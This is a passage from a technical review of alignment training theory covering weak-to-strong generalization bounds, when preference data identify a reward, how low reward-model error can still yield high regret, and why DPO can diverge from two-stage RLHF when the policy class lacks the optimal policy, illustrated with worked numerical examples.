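Mulgund and Pabbaraju traced much of the discrepancy to the failure of realizability in their experiments. To restore it, they replaced the true labels in the evaluation with the predictions of the best strong model, whose head was trained on the correct labels, so some head produces the target by construction. They then measured the losses of both supervisor and student against these predictions. Across the pooled language and image datasets, gain and misfit were much closer than before.

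For squared error and linear heads, a short calculation shows why this works. Let g* be the best approximation to the truth that the strong model's heads allow. Splitting every function into a part that the heads can express and a part that they cannot gives

gain = misfit − 2E[(w − p)(g − g*)].

The first factor in the last term is the part of the weak labels that the student fails to fit, and the second is the part of the truth that no head can fit. If the weak model has learned something true that the strong model's representation cannot express, the two parts overlap, and gain falls below misfit. As an extreme case, suppose a perfect supervisor gives labels y = x² for x between 0 and 1, and the student can only fit straight lines. The student's misfit and its true error are both 1/180, so the gain is −1/180. If gain is measured against g*, the last term vanishes and gain equals misfit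 for any data.

The agreement that Mulgund and Pabbaraju found after changing the target therefore supports their diagnosis and suggests that the nonconvex objective did little harm. It is not evidence that the students were closer to the truth than the first measurement showed. Anyone hoping to use misfit as a gauge of the gain could compute it without correct labels, even where no human can check the answers, but computing the correction term requires those labels. Without some independent reason to think that the strong model can represent the target, a measured misfit of 0.2 does not guarantee a gain of 0.2, or any gain.

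### Training every weight

Frozen representations make these theorems possible, but developers often fine-tune all of a model's weights. The class is then the set of functions the whole network can compute, and this set is not convex unless fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves almost linearly.

That class is also far richer. If it contains the weak model, the exact minimizer is a copy of the weak model, so the theory, taken literally, predicts that a flexible enough student gains nothing. Yet *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) recounts that Burns and colleagues found fine-tuning all the weights worked better than training only a head. Something other than projection onto the full class must therefore produce the gain.

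One way to drop convexity is to average over the randomness of training. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove that on average gain is at least misfit minus a residual, for any class of students, convex or not, and without realizability. For squared error the residual is

2 · √(average of d(p, g)) · √(average of d(p, w̄)),

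where w̄ is the average of all the weak models that could have led to the same student. The proof starts from the same expansion of the square as the projection inequality. Instead of using convexity to show that the cross term has the right sign, it only bounds how large the term can be.

The strength of this guarantee depends on w̄. If each student could have come from only one weak model, then w̄ = w and the result reduces to the triangle inequality, which holds for any three functions and guarantees no gain. The theorem is informative when many different weak models lead to nearly the same student, so that their errors average out. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens in one case, linear regression with a penalty on large weights. As the student grows, the residual goes to zero while the misfit converges to a positive value. A larger student therefore helps in this case, which the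 older theorem does not predict.

### Stopping before the student copies its teacher

In random-feature networks, a student can avoid errors its teacher makes. These networks have one hidden layer with random, frozen weights, and only the output weights are trained. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) follows a setup by Medvedev and colleagues in which the teacher has a limited number of hidden units and the student has infinitely many. The student's function class and training objective are both convex, and the student can represent the target. If trained to convergence, however, the student reproduces the teacher exactly, including its errors.

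If training stops at the right time, the same student's error is on the order of the square of the teacher's error. The student learns simple patterns faster than complicated ones. If the target is simple, the student learns it from the labels first, and by the time training stops it has barely begun to learn the patterns that contain most of the teacher's errors.

The square comes from the geometry of the teacher's fit. Scale the target g so that its average square is 1, and let L be the teacher's error. The teacher is the best fit available from its features, so the part of its output that lies along the target is (1 − L)g. A student that copied only this part would have an error of L², so a teacher error of 0.1 would become 0.01. Oliveira and Paquette show that no stopping time can give the student an error below L². Their results concern approximate formulas for the errors. They assume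 that these formulas describe actual ReLU networks, and the formulas closely match their simulations. Some targets don't allow the full improvement. If a target mixes simple and complicated parts, the best time to stop training for one part may be wrong for another.

This suggests a way the misfit theorem could still apply. A student that stops early has in effect projected the labels onto a smaller class, the patterns it has had time to learn. If that class is linear and contains the target, gain again equals misfit. Realizability then requires that the target be among the patterns the network learns early, which is a stronger assumption than that the whole network can represent it.

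A shortage of data can have the same effect as stopping early. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) analyse a teacher and a student with the same linear class and the same training rule, both trained to completion. In this case they vary only m, the number of examples that the teacher labels. The student misses the signal if m is too small and inherits the teacher's noise if m is too large. It beats the teacher when m is in between, even though it has no advantage in size. The range of m that works depends on the noise and on how the inputs vary, and it can split into two intervals. They cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding teacher-labelled examples similarly drove the gain towards zero eventually.

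### A ReLU network with a linear teacher

In random-feature models, the trainable part is linear. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) instead studies a student that learns its own features, a two-layer convolutional ReLU network whose first layer is trained. The student's objective and function class are both nonconvex. The teacher is a linear convolutional network.

Each input has three patches. Two contain signals that indicate the label, and the third is noise. Signals can be easy or hard, and a hard signal can appear with either sign, which makes it useless to a linear model. The teacher is linear, so it correctly classifies nearly all inputs with an easy signal but does no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals. The student's architecture can classify every input correctly.

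The student gains from inputs that contain both kinds of signal. The teacher labels these correctly on the strength of the easy signal, and the student learns the hard signal from them. It can then classify inputs that the teacher could only guess at. What happens next depends on the amount of data:

- With little data, the student fits all of the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, largely by memorizing noise. Above a certain number of examples this overfitting is benign, and the student still has a low error on new inputs. Below a threshold that differs only by a constant factor, it is harmful, and the student's error is at least 0.12 times the share of inputs with only hard signals. The teacher's error is about 0.5 times that share.
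- With plenty of data, the student learns both signals before it has time to memorize. At an early stopping point it gives the true label on every training example, even where the teacher's label is wrong.

Oh and colleagues prove both of these results. They also observed in simulations that continued training in the second case undoes the gain, but did not prove it. In one simulation the teacher was 85.1 percent accurate. A student with 75 examples ended up near that level, and one with 2,000 surpassed it. With 20,000 examples the student was nearly perfect early on, then got worse as it fitted more of the teacher's wrong labels. Their explanation is that once the student classifies most inputs correctly, the wrongly labelled ones have the largest losses and dominate the updates.

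An experiment on modified images of handwritten digits gives weaker support. The student was 1.4 percentage points worse than its teacher with 500 examples, 2.4 points better with 1,000, and 0.7 points better with 2,500. The standard deviations over five runs were between 1.2 and 4 points, so the student's gain relative to its teacher between 500 and 1,000 examples is more believable than the drop between 1,000 and 2,500.

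The convex theorem's guarantee applies to a student that has reduced its misfit as far as possible, but in these results the best ReLU student, given plenty of data, is one that has not fully minimized its misfit. Burns and colleagues had already seen signs of this, since early stopping helped in their reward-modelling experiments and on some of the language tasks.

### What pretraining contributes

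Oh and colleagues start the student from random weights, whereas Burns and colleagues used models with extensive pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this difference with a student that has a single nonlinear unit, f(u·x), and a target f(v·x) of the same form. Training has to turn u towards v, but a random u is almost perpendicular to v when x has many dimensions. For the hard choices of f that the paper considers, a student that starts there learns essentially nothing from a number of examples proportional to the dimension of x, even if the labels are correct.

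Pretraining gives the student a starting direction closer to v. The loss is nonconvex overall, but within some distance of v it satisfies

(gradient at u) · (u − v) ≥ μ‖u − v‖² − φ‖u − v‖,

where μ measures how strongly the loss curves around the truth and φ bounds the bias that the weak labels add to the gradient. The right side is positive as long as u is further than φ/μ from v, so on average a small training step moves the student towards the truth. Closer in, the teacher's bias can win, and improvement stalls. This local property does the work that convexity of the whole objective would otherwise do. The region that Yao and colleagues can guarantee is small, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees around v depending on f, though in their simulations it reached about 50 degrees.

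They also tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to beat their weak supervisors and later ones succeeded, with a fairly sharp transition. This fits the idea that pretraining must first bring the answer within reach, although a single unit is a very simple stand-in for a language model.

Awano and Suzuki study a two-layer reward model that learns over many gradient steps. They assume that pretraining has already narrowed the relevant feature to an s-dimensional subspace, where s may be far smaller than the input dimension. The student then finds the feature in about s^1.5 steps, up to logarithmic factors, and retains what it knew about other tasks. The training is unusual in that the student draws its inputs mostly from that subspace and the algorithm clips and transforms the weak labels. The weak model's errors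 also limit the guaranteed accuracy. The theorem therefore shows that weak labels can bring out a skill the student almost had, but not that the student surpasses its teacher.

None of these analyses of nonconvex students needs a convex class, but the ones that follow gradient training all still assume some form of realizability. The ReLU network can classify every input correctly, the single unit has the same form as its target, and the reward model's subspace contains the right feature. For a real language model, nobody can check such a condition directly on tasks that people cannot grade.

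To test the misfit theorem directly under full fine-tuning, one would train all of a language model's weights on weak labels and compare its gain in cross-entropy with its misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju left open how tightly their inequality holds for classes larger than linear heads. Burns and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They fine-tuned all the weights and found that adding a loss term that reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor improved its performance. This agrees with the direction of the theorem, but it doesn't show whether the gain is as large as the misfit.

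## Reward identifiability when the model of the human or the reward is wrong

Weak-to-strong training uses labels that are attempts at the right answer, whereas reward learning uses people's choices and has to infer the unobserved reward behind them. A theorem about reward learning therefore has to assume a rule by which rewards lead to choices, in addition to any assumptions about the class of reward models. If the rule is right, unlimited data can identify the reward, up to changes that don't affect behaviour. Some errors in the rule have no effect, but others, however small, can make a good action look bad.

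### What choices reveal about a reward

One can solve the Bradley–Terry model for the reward:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log [P / (1 − P)],

where P is the probability that people choose y₁ over y₂. Unlimited comparisons reveal P. If the compared pairs link all the responses to a prompt in a chain, they therefore fix every reward for that prompt, except for a constant added to all of them. The constant can't change which response is best. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, remove it by requiring the reward's parameters to sum to zero.

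Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour over many steps. At each step, a person in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ with a probability given by a transition model, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, scales a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. A Boltzmann-rational person takes action a with probability proportional to exp(b · Q(s, a)), so better actions are more likely. A higher b, or equivalently a lower temperature, means fewer mistakes.

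Skalse and Abate prove that the policy of a Boltzmann-rational person determines the reward up to two kinds of change:

- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state. Summed along a path with discounting, these terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no action can affect. Adding a constant k to every reward is a special case, with Φ = −k/(1 − γ) everywhere.
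- Redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies, and the only other change that preserves this ranking is multiplication by a positive constant. The same result holds for a person who maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, another common model. A perfectly optimal person reveals less, because their behaviour shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. This is enough to recover the optimal policies, but usually not how the reward ranks the other policies.

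### Wrong about people or wrong about rewards

These results require two kinds of realizability. People must choose by the assumed rule, and their reward must belong to the class of reward models.

Suppose people choose response A over B 73 percent of the time, and B over C 73 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these rates implies a reward difference of 1, so people should choose A over C 88 percent of the time. If they do so only 60 percent of the time, no reward function fits all three rates, even if it can assign any value to each response. The inferred reward then depends on which pairs people compared. Comparing A with B and B with C implies that A's reward is 2 higher than C's, while comparing A with C directly implies a difference of only 0.4.

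Now suppose people follow Bradley–Terry exactly and care only about accuracy, but the reward model can score only length. A richer reward class would fix this problem but not the previous one. Shi and colleagues show that when the true reward lies outside the reward class, two-stage RLHF can produce a suboptimal policy even with unlimited data and a policy class that contains the best policy.

The usual rules of choice assume that people discount exponentially and are indifferent to risk. Skalse and Abate cite a long line of behavioural research suggesting that people do not discount exponentially and often care about risk. One could learn the rule of choice together with the reward, but different pairs of rule and reward can produce the same behaviour: someone who always picks the best action under a reward R behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst under −R. Skalse and Abate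 point to impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), which show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out degenerate solutions like this one.

### Which errors about people do no harm

Skalse and Abate give an exact condition. Let f be the rule that the learner assumes, mapping each reward to a policy, and let g be the rule that people actually follow. Call two rewards equivalent if they rank all policies the same way. Suppose that f itself is informative enough, so that any two rewards it maps to the same policy are equivalent. Then the learner always recovers a reward equivalent to the true one if and only if

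g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t replaces each reward by an equivalent one. In words, people with reward R must behave exactly as the learner would expect of people with some equivalent reward.

If the condition holds, the learner observes f(t(R)) and infers some reward that f maps to the same policy. That reward is equivalent to t(R), and so to R. For the converse, robustness by definition requires that f can produce every policy that g produces, so we can choose t(R) to be any reward that f maps to g(R). Since the learner might infer t(R), robustness also requires t(R) to be equivalent to R.

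A learner that assumes the wrong temperature still ranks all policies correctly. Suppose three actions have values of 0, 1 and 3, and people choose with b = 2 while the learner assumes b = 1. The learner infers values of 0, 2 and 6, which are double the true values and so rank every policy the same way. For the Boltzmann-rational model, Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong temperature is the only kind of error that always preserves the full ranking, though the true temperature may depend on the reward in any way.

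If one only wants the optimal policies, the same model tolerates much more error. People only need to take every action with some positive probability and have the optimal actions in each state be exactly their most likely ones. By contrast, a learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can't tolerate any error in that assumption.

A wrong transition model fails the test, however small the error. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability and earns a reward of 1 either way. A learner whose model gives probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 can explain the behaviour with a reward of 99 for reaching A and −101 for reaching B, since 0.51 × 99 − 0.49 × 101 = 1. With the true probabilities, those rewards give the action an expected value of −1. A wider spread between the two rewards would make the mistake larger.

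A wrong discount factor causes the same problem. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.99 but the learner uses 0.98. The learner can then add 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to its inferred reward and still fit the person's behaviour equally well. At the person's discount factor, the term that would leave optimal behaviour unchanged is 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the learner's addition includes a spurious penalty of 0.01Φ(s′) for entering s′. The data don't limit Φ, so this penalty can be arbitrarily large. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, for example, the penalty for entering it is 10.

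Skalse and Abate measure errors in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank policies identically, to 1, for opposite rewards. The distance between two rewards is small if and only if optimizing one in place of the other has a small worst-case loss. If the assumed discount factor or transition model is wrong at all, no error bound below 0.5 holds. Even with a correct model of how the human chooses, two rewards that explain the old behaviour equally well can be a distance of 1 apart in a new environment with a different transition model or discount factor.

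These are worst cases over all possible rewards. A learner biased toward small or simple rewards would probably not infer 99 and −101 when 1 and 1 would do nearly as well. Skalse and Abate discuss adding assumptions about the true reward or the learner's bias and find that most of their analysis carries over, but they leave measuring practical learners to future work.

They also prove that, for any rule under which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a nearly opposite inferred reward. The proof relies on cases where people are almost indifferent. If two options differ in reward by 0.01, the better one has a 50.25 percent chance of being chosen, and an observer who underestimates that chance by half a percentage point gets the preference backwards. They note that one can exclude such cases by assuming that people care at least a certain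 amount.

When a chatbot's whole response counts as a single action, there are no later steps, so the discount factor and transition model are irrelevant. For AI agents that act over many steps, a reward learned from demonstrations depends on both.

### A convex case: linear rewards

So far the data have been unlimited and convexity has played no part. Zhu and colleagues study what happens with n comparisons, using a reward that is linear in its parameters:

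r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d features and θ is the list of weights that training chooses. For a language model, this amounts to training only the head, as in the weak-to-strong theorems.

Let z be the difference between the features of the preferred response and those of the rejected one. The loss on a comparison is log(1 + exp(−θ · z)), which is convex in θ. Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the exact minimizer satisfies

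root-mean-square error ≤ (C/κ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a constant and the error is in the predicted reward differences, averaged over the pairs in the data. The number κ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves. If no two rewards can differ by more than M, it is 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)). Raising M from 2 to 10 increases 1/κ from about 10 to about 22,000. When people almost always agree, each comparison says little about how large the difference is.

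Each assumption has its own job in the proof:

- Because people follow Bradley–Terry and the true reward is in the class, the slope of the loss at the true θ averages to zero. On n comparisons it is only noise, of order √(d/n).
- The exact minimizer has a loss no higher than the true θ has.
- Convexity, with curvature of at least κ, means that moving a distance D from the true θ adds at least κD² to the loss, apart from what the slope can offset, which is at most D times the noise. The minimizer is therefore within noise/κ of the truth.

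If people do not follow Bradley–Terry or the true reward is outside the class, the slope averages to zero at the best-fitting θ rather than at the true reward. The same argument then shows that the estimate converges to that θ, so more data concentrates the estimate around a wrong reward.

One kind of misspecification does not prevent the reward from being identified. People often rank K responses at once, and developers split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons. The pairs are not independent, so the resulting loss is not the true likelihood. Zhu and colleagues show that minimizing this loss still recovers the right reward in the limit under the usual extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings, because each pair still follows Bradley–Terry. The estimate is less precise, however. In simulations with K = 4 and K = 9, using the true likelihood gave smaller errors,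 and the gap was wider for K = 9.

### A good fit and a bad choice

The bound covers reward differences between the pairs in the data, weighted by how often each kind of pair appears. A policy may have to choose between other responses. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
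| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

People compare responses 1 and 2 in n − 1 of n comparisons and responses 2 and 3 in the other. Only the comparison of responses 2 and 3 gives information about the first feature's weight, whose true value is −1. Response 2 wins that comparison by chance with a probability of about 27 percent. The fitted weight is then positive, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring response picks 1 or 2, whose reward is at least 1 lower than that of response 4. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n is.

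The theorem still holds because the mistake barely changes the data-weighted error. With 10,000 comparisons, an error of 2 in the first weight contributes only 0.02 to the root-mean-square error. The policy in this example is bad even though the reward is realizable, the choice rule is correct, the loss is convex and training finds the exact minimizer.

The remedy is a pessimistic learner, which keeps every θ consistent with the data, scores each policy by the lowest reward that any of them gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. If the true θ is in this set, the chosen policy's true value is at least its score, which is at least the best policy's score. The best policy's score is below its true value only by the uncertainty about that policy. The data therefore have to cover the good responses but not every bad one. In the example, responses 1 and 2 depend on the uncertain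 first weight and response 4 does not, so the pessimistic learner's loss falls in proportion to 1/√n.

Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with between 10 and 500 comparisons, 100 times for each sample size. As the number of comparisons grew, the data-weighted error of the ordinary estimate shrank as predicted, but the policy based on it remained poor, while the pessimistic policy improved. They see the KL penalty in RLHF as a practical form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover.

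### What fails for a deep reward model

When training also changes the features, the loss need not be convex. Let Δ be the difference in reward between the preferred and the rejected response. The curvature of the loss with respect to the weights is then

σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) · ∇Δ∇Δᵀ − (1 − σ(Δ)) · ∇²Δ,

where ∇Δ and ∇²Δ are the first and second derivatives of Δ with respect to the weights. The first term is never negative, and for a linear reward it is the only one. The second can have either sign, so the lower limit κ disappears.

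Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards whose second derivatives are limited. The extended bound has an extra term, proportional to that limit, that does not shrink as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it. For ordinary networks, a bound on the distance between weights probably can't shrink to zero without some further restriction, because reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the reward. A useful bound would have to be on the reward function itself.

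Pessimism is also harder to apply when the reward is a neural network. With a linear reward, the set of plausible θ is an ellipsoid, and a simple formula gives each policy's worst case. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network, and suggest approximations from other work on learning from fixed datasets.

The part of the argument that relies on realizability still holds when the reward is not linear. The expected loss is a cross-entropy, so the true reward minimizes it. A network that gets close to this minimum predicts people's choices well on pairs like those in its training data, but it may be wrong about other pairs.

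### Low error with high regret

A reward model can go wrong because its class lacks the true reward, or because other rewards in the class fit the data equally well. Enlarging the network helps with the first problem but can worsen the second, since a larger class contains more rewards that fit the data. For example, if the better answer in every comparison is also the longer one, a reward for length fits as well as a reward for quality.

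In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low expected test error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, where regret is the true reward lost by optimizing the learned one. But they also show that for any fixed level of error, regret can still be high under some realistic data distributions. They call this an error-regret mismatch.

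Suppose a reward model has an average absolute error of ε over the data, and every possible response has a probability of at least m in the data. Then its error on any single response is at most ε/m, so choosing the highest-scoring response loses at most 2ε/m in true reward compared with choosing the best one. This bound is useful when choosing between ten responses, but a language model has so many possible responses that m is practically zero, which makes the bound useless.

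Fluri and colleagues find that similar problems persist with the kind of regularization that RLHF uses. Suppose ordinary responses have a true reward of 1, which the reward model predicts correctly. One response in a thousand from the original model is worthless, with a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it a 2, so the average error is only 0.002. The policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. With β = 0.5, the worthless responses rise from 0.1 to 0.7 percent of the output. With β = 0.1, they make up 96 percent. A strong penalty keeps them rare, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

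Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in experiments on simulated tasks. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, they trained reward models on comparisons of behaviour and then trained policies on those rewards. The reward models had very low test error, but optimizing them often led the policy into situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward low. Noisy preferences, missing information about the state, and irrelevant features that correlated with the preferences all made this worse. One would expect this when the reward is underdetermined, although missing information can also leave the reward model unable to represent the true reward.

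Reward models for language models show signs of the same problem. Zhu and colleagues link their four-response example to an earlier experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in which the true reward first rose and then fell as a policy optimized a learned reward. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared the accuracy of reward models with the quality of the policies trained on them, in a synthetic setting where both could be measured. The correlation was positive but weak, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

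Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *reWordBench*. They altered the inputs of a standard benchmark for reward models in ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing. Accuracy fell substantially, in some cases well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. They then trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, which roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one difficult part of the benchmark. This suggests that underdetermination was part of the problem, since the network could represent better rewards that ordinary training on comparisons had not picked out.

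Reward models also disagree where the data only weakly constrain the reward. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token response to questions about values. Models trained for similar purposes differed considerably in what they scored highest and lowest. The models differed in size and architecture, so this doesn't isolate the cause. But if Bradley–Terry data from similar people had identified a reward, the models should have learned similar rewards.

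### Whether the right ranking is enough

One reply is that the exact reward is unnecessary. If a reward model correctly ranks the responses the policy produces, training should still push the policy in the right direction, and errors on strings no model would write don't matter.

This is right for picking the single best response from a list, since only the top of the ranking matters. Skalse and Abate's result on optimal policies also supports it, because the Boltzmann-rational model finds the best actions under almost any kind of noise, as long as people choose those actions most often.

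But policies are probability distributions over responses, and a reward model that ranks the responses correctly can still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the reward model gives them 0, 2 and 3, which preserves their order. A policy that splits evenly between the worst and best responses has an expected reward of 1.5 under both the true reward and the reward model. A policy that always gives the middle response has a true reward of 1, but the reward model gives it 2 and so ranks it above the better policy. This kind of error may matter when a policy cannot produce the best response reliably.

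The KL penalty also makes the scale of the reward matter. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the final policy as halving β. A wrong temperature therefore changes how far RLHF moves the model, even though it doesn't change the ranking of policies by reward. Developers can correct for this by tuning β. Scale also affects how fast training proceeds. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that policy training can be extremely slow even when the reward model ranks responses perfectly, if the rewards of the policy's typical responses barely differ.

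The larger difficulty is that a policy's responses change as it trains. A reward model may rank the original model's responses correctly and still fail on those the optimized policy has learned to write, as happened in Tien and colleagues' experiments. Developers can collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model, which tests the ranking repeatedly instead of once. Zhu and colleagues point out that when the reward is linear, developers can calculate which new comparisons would be most informative. These are the comparisons between responses whose difference in features the existing data cover worst. A deep reward model's features shift as it learns, and Zhu and colleagues leave open how to construct valid confidence bounds in that case.

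## When the policy class does not contain the optimal policy: DPO and two-stage RLHF

Two-stage RLHF learns a reward, then searches the policy class for the policy that does best on it. DPO replaces this search with a formula for the optimal policy, but the formula requires the policy class to contain that policy. When it does not, the two methods can produce different policies even with unlimited data and perfect optimization, and DPO can leave the model worse than before training.

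### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF objective, average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀). For a reward r, define the policy

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

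Z(x) does not depend on π, so the best policy is the one with the smallest divergence from π*. A tabular class contains π*, so the minimum divergence is zero. The closed form requires the tabular assumption only at this step, and a smaller class that contained π* would also work. If the class does not contain π*, the best available policy is a projection of π* onto the class, and there is no general formula for it.

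The rest of the derivation turns the formula around:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log [π*(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π*(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)]).

DPO replaces π* with the trainable policy π and minimizes the cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities and people's choices. The quantity β log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] is the policy's implicit reward. Suppose β = 1 and π₀ gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives them 0.73 and 0.27 has implicit rewards of about 0.38 and −0.62. These differ by about 1, so the predicted probability that people choose the likelier response is also 0.73.

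Rafailov and colleagues prove that this change of variables does not restrict the reward. Every reward equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This is plausible because K responses to a prompt have K − 1 free reward differences and K − 1 free probabilities. But the policy class must contain the policy that encodes a given reward, and only a tabular class guarantees this for every reward.

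The equivalence with two-stage RLHF follows if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons link all the responses to each prompt, and training finds exact minimizers. If the reward class contains the true reward, two-stage RLHF learns it, and if the policy class contains π*, the policy search then returns π*. With the same policy class, DPO also returns π*, because its cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, and π* is the only policy that achieves this.

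The optimal policy π* may still rank a rejected response above a preferred one. Suppose β = 1, the preferred response has a reward 1 higher, and π₀ makes the rejected response ten times as likely. The optimal policy multiplies the preferred response's odds by e, so the rejected response remains 3.7 times as likely. With a tabular policy and unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons, DPO and RLHF still both return π*, because the derivation of their equivalence doesn't use the ranking. The misranking comes from the KL penalty they share. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the equivalence fails in such cases. They are right that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly, since the loss measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. They propose adding constraints that push the preferred response ahead, but their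 equivalence theorem for the constrained method also assumes that the policy class is at least approximately realizable.

### DPO as a projection weighted by the data

Gopalan and colleagues describe what DPO does when the class lacks π*. Its exact minimizer is the policy whose implicit reward r̂ minimizes

Σ n(y, y′) · KL(P(y, y′) ‖ P̂(y, y′)),

where n(y, y′) is the number of times people compared y with y′, P is the true probability of each choice, and P̂ is the probability that r̂ implies. If some policy encodes the true reward, it brings every term to zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the policy has to trade off errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the counts set the terms of the trade. The straight line fitted to y = x² in the same way depended on which inputs the sample contained.

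Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single weight θ and gives the responses probabilities in proportion to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1). Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the expected reward is 2. Apart from a constant, the implicit rewards are (s, −s, 0), where s = βθ. Each pair of responses calls for a different s:

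| Pair | True difference in reward | Difference the policy encodes | Best s for this pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1 | 2s | −0.5 |
| A minus C | 1 | s | 1 |
| B minus C | 2 | −s | −2 |

The best response is B, so s should be negative. But the comparisons between A and C favour a positive s, because the only way for this policy to raise A above C is to lower B by the same amount. Setting the slope of the loss at s = 0 against the counts shows that DPO moves the wrong way whenever

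n(A, C) > 2 n(A, B) + 1.65 n(B, C).

If people compare A with C ten times as often as either other pair, the minimizer is s = 0.40, which gives θ = 0.5 when β = 0.8. The probability of B, the best response, falls from 33 to 19 percent, and the expected reward falls from 2 to about 1.88. If people compare all pairs equally often, s is −0.43, θ is close to −0.5, and the expected reward is about 2.20.

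Two-stage RLHF can't make this mistake if it has learned the true reward. The starting policy is in the class and has no KL penalty, so a policy that beats it on the objective must have at least as high an expected reward.

The implicit rewards in this example form a straight line, which is a convex set. Convexity alone doesn't prevent the failure, because the projection inequality also requires the true reward to lie in the set. In likelihood displacement, the preferred and rejected responses typically both become less likely. The failure here is more severe, because the best response loses probability while a worse one gains it.

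### Why full coverage does not help

A common explanation for DPO's failures is poor coverage, meaning that the data contain too few of the responses a policy might choose. According to earlier theory, DPO needs global coverage, a limit on how much more likely a response can be under any policy in the class than under π₀. The example of A, B and C meets this condition, because no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as it is under π₀. The analysis also assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses.

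Coverage ensures that the data are enough to estimate how often people prefer each response to each other one. But three responses have two independent differences in reward, and better coverage does not help a policy with only one weight match both. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to find the optimal policy. In the earlier four-response example of reward learning, by contrast, the reward class was correct and the problem was that people rarely compared one of the pairs.

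The example requires unbalanced counts. Rafailov and colleagues recommend drawing both responses in each pair from π₀, which here would make all three pairs equally common and move θ in the right direction. But they note that developers would like to reuse public preference datasets, whose pairs may come from other models, and then the counts depend on how someone else collected the data.

### AuxDPO's extra variables

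For two-stage RLHF, some differences between the true reward and the implicit reward are harmless. Gopalan and colleagues identify them for large β, when the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The reward then affects the change in the weights only through the average

E[r(x, y) · ∇log π₀(y|x)]

over prompts and responses from π₀, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Adding any function δ for which E[δ · ∇log π₀] = 0 leaves the RLHF solution the same.

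AuxDPO adds such a δ to the implicit reward and trains it along with the policy. In the example, the gradients at the start are (1, −1, 0), so δ can be any vector that gives A and B the same value. The true rewards then split exactly:

(2, 3, 1) = −0.5 · (1, −1, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1).

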